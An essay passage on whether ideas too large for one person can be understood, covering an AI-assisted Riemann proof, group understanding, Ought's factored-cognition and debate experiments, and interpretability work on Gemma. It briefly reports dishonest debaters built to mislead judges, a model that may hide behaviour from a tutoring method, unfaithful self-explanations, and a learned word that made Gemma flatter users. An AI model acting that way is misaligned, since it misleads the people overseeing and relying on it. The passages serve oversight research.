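Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, perhaps very soon, and suspects that he made some odd and unnecessary choices in it. Sernau's rewrite removed more than 99% of the lines in five days, which supports this expectation. But most of what Sernau removed was probably repetition and packaging, which are much easier to remove than a hard idea. The next reduction would require a better argument for the two bounds. Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand, thought distilling its ideas would take years.

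The proof is now short enough for a determined person to work through. Suppose each of the 12 fields takes three textbooks to learn, and each textbook takes about 500 hours. Someone starting from scratch would need 18,000 hours, or nine working years. Reading Liu's text at an hour a page would add 700 hours, plus the time to study the published results it cites. A number theorist would already know several of the fields and could start much further along.

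Mastering the core of the proof is a harder test than reading every page. Before Liu's proof begins, the reader meets 16 linked quantities that depend on x and control the sizes of everything else. At x = 10,000, the chain has 128 lifts and one of the spaces has 3⁴² dimensions, or about 10²⁰. Nobody can picture that space, but mathematicians routinely reason about such spaces. A reader who can hold about four things in mind will have more trouble keeping track of the 16 quantities, unless they know what each one is for and can group them.

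The inequality mR ≤ 4L shows that parts of the proof compress into a few chunks. There is no sign yet that the lower bound can't be compressed too, but two weeks is too short to expect anyone to have found out. A number theorist who had mastered the lower bound could say which of the 16 quantities could change without breaking the proof, and why.

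## Can an idea too large for one person be understood in parts?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on about 12 fields of mathematics. If a specialist in each field studied that field's share, together they could follow every step, though none would have followed the whole proof. People can also try to shrink a large idea by naming its parts, or leave it large and study only the parts they choose.

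### Results that no one person could check

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose published results had 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. That is already more than three 50-year careers, so nobody could have done the experiment alone. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

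Hardwig's argument concerns chains of trust. In such an experiment, Ann might measure a particle's track on a photograph. Carl trusts her measurement and uses it to work out the track's true length. Ben measures the particle's speed. Dora trusts Ben and Carl, divides the length by the speed to find how long the particle lasted, and tells Eve. The answer is well supported, but nobody in the chain has all the evidence for it.

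If this counts as knowledge, Hardwig sees two possibilities. Dora and Eve may know the answer "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. Alternatively, only the group knows it, and its members should say "we know" instead of "I know". He thinks the second may be easier to accept because it keeps the old requirement that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence. But then the group itself must understand the answer, and philosophers disagree about whether a group can.

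### Can a group understand something?

Kenneth Boyd argues in *Group Understanding* that a group can understand what no member does. Understanding requires grasping how a fact depends on the reasons for it, and it is hard to see how a group could do that if none of its members did. Boyd compares group understanding to four friends pulling a man out of a river with a rope. None of them could hold the rope alone, but together they can hold it and steer him around obstacles. He suggests that a group grasps an idea when its members together have the reasons for it and knowingly rely on one another to reach an understanding that none could reach alone.

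His main example is a car repair shop with separate specialists for engines, brakes and wheel alignment. A car makes an odd noise because of combined faults in its brakes and alignment. The mechanics trust each other and talk, so they can work out the cause and explain it to the owner. At a second shop, equally skilled mechanics distrust each other and work separately. They may stop the noise, but they can't say why it happened.

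The example also partly supports the opposite view. To explain the noise, someone has to connect the two faults, and whoever does so understands the noise, even if they know little about brakes. Boyd could reply that the shop as a whole understands more than this person, because it can also explain each fault. But the shop couldn't explain the noise until somebody connected them.

Khalifa and Goldberg argue in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* that we need not think of a scientific community as something that understands. People speak loosely when they say that the neuroscientific community understands how hunger affects aggression. On this account, they should mean that at least one neuroscientist understands it, partly thanks to the rest of the community, and has communicated it in the accepted way. That neuroscientist may depend on many others. One paragraph on hunger and aggression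 in a review article cites 12 publications with 67 authors. Khalifa and Goldberg take no position on smaller groups such as laboratories, so they don't contradict Boyd about the repair shop.

They also discuss programs that discover causes and publish the results automatically. If a thermometer posts a fluid's temperature on a website that nobody visits, nobody in the laboratory knows the temperature, although they could find out. By the same reasoning, if nobody has read an AI's proof, people have a chance to understand it but don't understand it yet.

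A group can do much of what the third grade of grasp requires. *Group Understanding* cites the crew of the USS Palau, who brought the ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction, though none of them could have done so alone. The fourth grade is harder to divide among people. Specialists might each rebuild their own part of a proof, but to extend it, someone has to change one part and see how that affects the others. A person who can keep track of those connections can leave the rest to the specialists, but adding more people won't help if the connections are too complicated for anyone to follow.

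### Small pieces that did not add up

The American non-profit Ought tested how far people can divide up thinking. In factored cognition, people break a hard task into small pieces that others can do without knowing what the whole task is.

In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers took part in Ought's relay experiment. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. A single person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. After 48 hours of work in total, the relays had solved only 4 of 40 problems, though many problems had few players. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on a program with a faulty line that none of them fixed. One player made the most progress when there was a clear next task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

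Ought then switched from solving problems to judging answers, which is often easier. *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge has to find out what a critic thought of a music album but can read at most 650 characters. Two experts who have read the whole review give different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. Neither can lie about quotations from the review. The judge can ask up to six questions. Both experts reply to each one, and a different judge decides in the same way which reply to believe. Ought had not shown that this method worked reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question.

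In another experiment, Ought (2020) split arguments about 49 film reviews into steps. Of these arguments, 24 supported true claims and 25 supported false ones. Each had a main claim, smaller claims supporting it, and quotations supporting those. An opponent added quotations that pointed the other way. Each judge saw only one step, and the method accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely. Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, to keep false acceptances rare. With these settings, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. People who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. With other settings, the method was right between 55% and 67% of the time.

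One false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political message was spreading around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the critic emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges did not notice the difference. In another review, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that the characters were at high school. Remarks scattered through the rest of the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear.

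These arguments had at most two levels. Ought expected larger ones to work better but ended the experiments at the end of 2019, so they don't show what a better design could achieve, though they do show why some tasks are easier to divide than others. Each step of a Lean proof states everything it depends on, so a computer can verify the whole proof by checking the steps separately. In a review, the meaning of a sentence can depend on another sentence three paragraphs away. Explanations in ordinary language are often more like the review, and even when the separate judgments combine correctly, each judge has followed only one step.

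### New words for machine concepts

A good name can make the connections between parts easier to hold in mind, because it lets a person treat several things as one chunk. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that AI systems have and people lack. The words should be neither too specific, like a name for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, nor so general that they convey very little, like "thing".

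Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words can describe any concept at length, because a long description is hard to use as part of something else. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and couldn't form the word "houseboat".

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word with its own list, E, and include the word in requests to the model. Each request x comes with a preferred answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Training then looks for the numbers that give

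the smallest average value of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where L is a penalty that shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. Training changes only E, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the new word.

Two of their three demonstrations taught human concepts to Gemma, a Google model. One new word made its answers longer and another made them more varied. Without the second word, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly when guessing a number from 1 to 9 that it had only about a 20% chance of finding a hidden number in 100 guesses. Random guessing has a 69% chance in ten. The second word greatly improved Gemma's chances.

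The third demonstration used a concept taken from Gemma itself. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word stood for whatever Gemma scores highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused on safety grounds. On average, Gemma gave the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. The researchers could see that refusing was part of what Gemma scores poorly. But this is hardly a superhuman idea, and the experiments did not test whether other people could learn a concept from a new word.

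A model's own definition of a new word it has learned can mislead people. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes asking Gemma for synonyms of such words, then using the synonyms in requests. Some made sense, such as "nonfunctional" for a word that produced incorrect answers. But asking for an "unrivaled" answer led Gemma to flatter the user, which few people would have guessed.

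Someone who knows only the name of a concept, like Feynman's students in Rio, is at the first level of understanding. To use the concept, they also need examples and someone to correct their mistakes.

### A tutor that keeps track of the learner

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, should teach people its concepts through conversation. The model would track what the user knows and what confuses them. It would then choose tasks slightly too hard for them to do alone but possible with help, a range that the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development.

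Their example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", design puzzles for that player and answer questions about them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's real concepts had examples, but they had no names for the concepts and nobody to answer their questions.

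Trials of AI tutors in introductory physics suggest that this could work well. But in those lessons, human teachers already knew the subject and the usual mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour the model is hiding. The method is also hard to evaluate, because each lesson changes with the learner's replies. They suggest asking the model for a written summary at the end, which other people could check.

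Another problem, raised in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), is that a model's fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. How much this matters depends on what the learner wants to understand. An explanation that helps a chess player find winning moves in new positions has taught them something about chess, even if AlphaZero's network doesn't work the way the explanation describes. But if the learner wants to know why an AI made a particular decision, an explanation that doesn't match the computation is false.

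Conversation could take people to the third grade of grasp, and perhaps the fourth, for ideas that have a structure they can learn.

### Zooming in on one step in a million

Some ideas will stay large however well a tutor explains them. An interactive text could present such an idea as a ten-line summary and expand any line into ten more detailed ones on request. The second level would have 100 lines, the third 1,000, and the sixth a million. To reach any line on the sixth level, a reader would read ten lines at each level, or sixty in all, which would take ten minutes at ten seconds a line. Reading every line at every level would take about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Even the 17.4 million lines of the original Riemann proof would need only two more levels, if someone could write good summaries of them.

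Splitting an argument into steps lets readers check any step they doubt, and lets other people point them to one. Ought's trees of questions were endless, so it had the honest and dishonest experts agree on a single path to explore. Similarly, someone who knew where a million-step argument went wrong could lead a reader to the mistake in sixty lines. Without that guide, a reader checking 100 steps at random would need nearly 17 hours and have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a single wrong step.

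Zooming also makes it hard to see how the parts constrain each other. A million steps form about 500 billion pairs, and fewer than one pair in 100,000 appears in the same group of ten lines. Most pairs are unrelated, but some constrain each other. Suppose a step in the first branch works only if a quantity m is below 100, and a step in the ninth branch works only if m is above 200. A reader who opens either step alone will find nothing wrong with it, but the argument fails because no value of m meets both conditions.

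A careful writer could state the conditions on m in the top summary, and an index could list every step that uses m. That works well for a few quantities, but Liu's version of the Riemann proof has 16 that depend on one another, too many to fit in a ten-line summary or hold in working memory. A computer can confirm that all the conditions are compatible, but that wouldn't tell the reader why they are.

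So readers can reach the second grade of grasp for any step they choose to open, and take the others on trust. They can reach the third grade when a summary contains an idea they can use without opening it, such as the inequality mR ≤ 4L in the Riemann proof. To rebuild the argument, they would also need to know why its author divided it into those parts.

### When the short version is wrong

A simplified version of an idea can be convincing and wrong, whether it is a colleague's report, a definition or a summary. For example, a false summary of Euclid's proof is that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a new prime. This is true in the first five cases, which give 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311. A cautious reader testing each case would find the mistake only at the sixth, 30,031, which is not prime, but would find it sooner by reading the part of the proof being summarized.

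People also tend to believe what they read. In Ought's film-review experiment, judges rated most steps, on average, as more than 50% likely to be true, even when the claims were false. In one analysis, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. It may help to decide what evidence a claim needs before looking at what the explainer offers. Readers should also choose for themselves some of the steps to examine, since an explainer who wants to mislead them will direct them to the sound ones.

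Checking also needs something the explainer can't fake. In Ought's game, this was the text of the review. For a mathematical argument, it could be a Lean proof of the exact statement in doubt, and for a scientific theory, a new experiment.

When none of these is available, readers can ask someone else. Hardwig warns that a layperson who questions an expert will catch only the more obvious frauds. The layperson can ask other experts about the first one and consider whether that expert has an interest in the answer, but will still be relying on experts. Someone who doubts one AI's explanation can ask another company's model to look for mistakes in it. But if the two models learned from much the same text, they may share a misconception, so a correct prediction about a new case is better evidence than their agreement.
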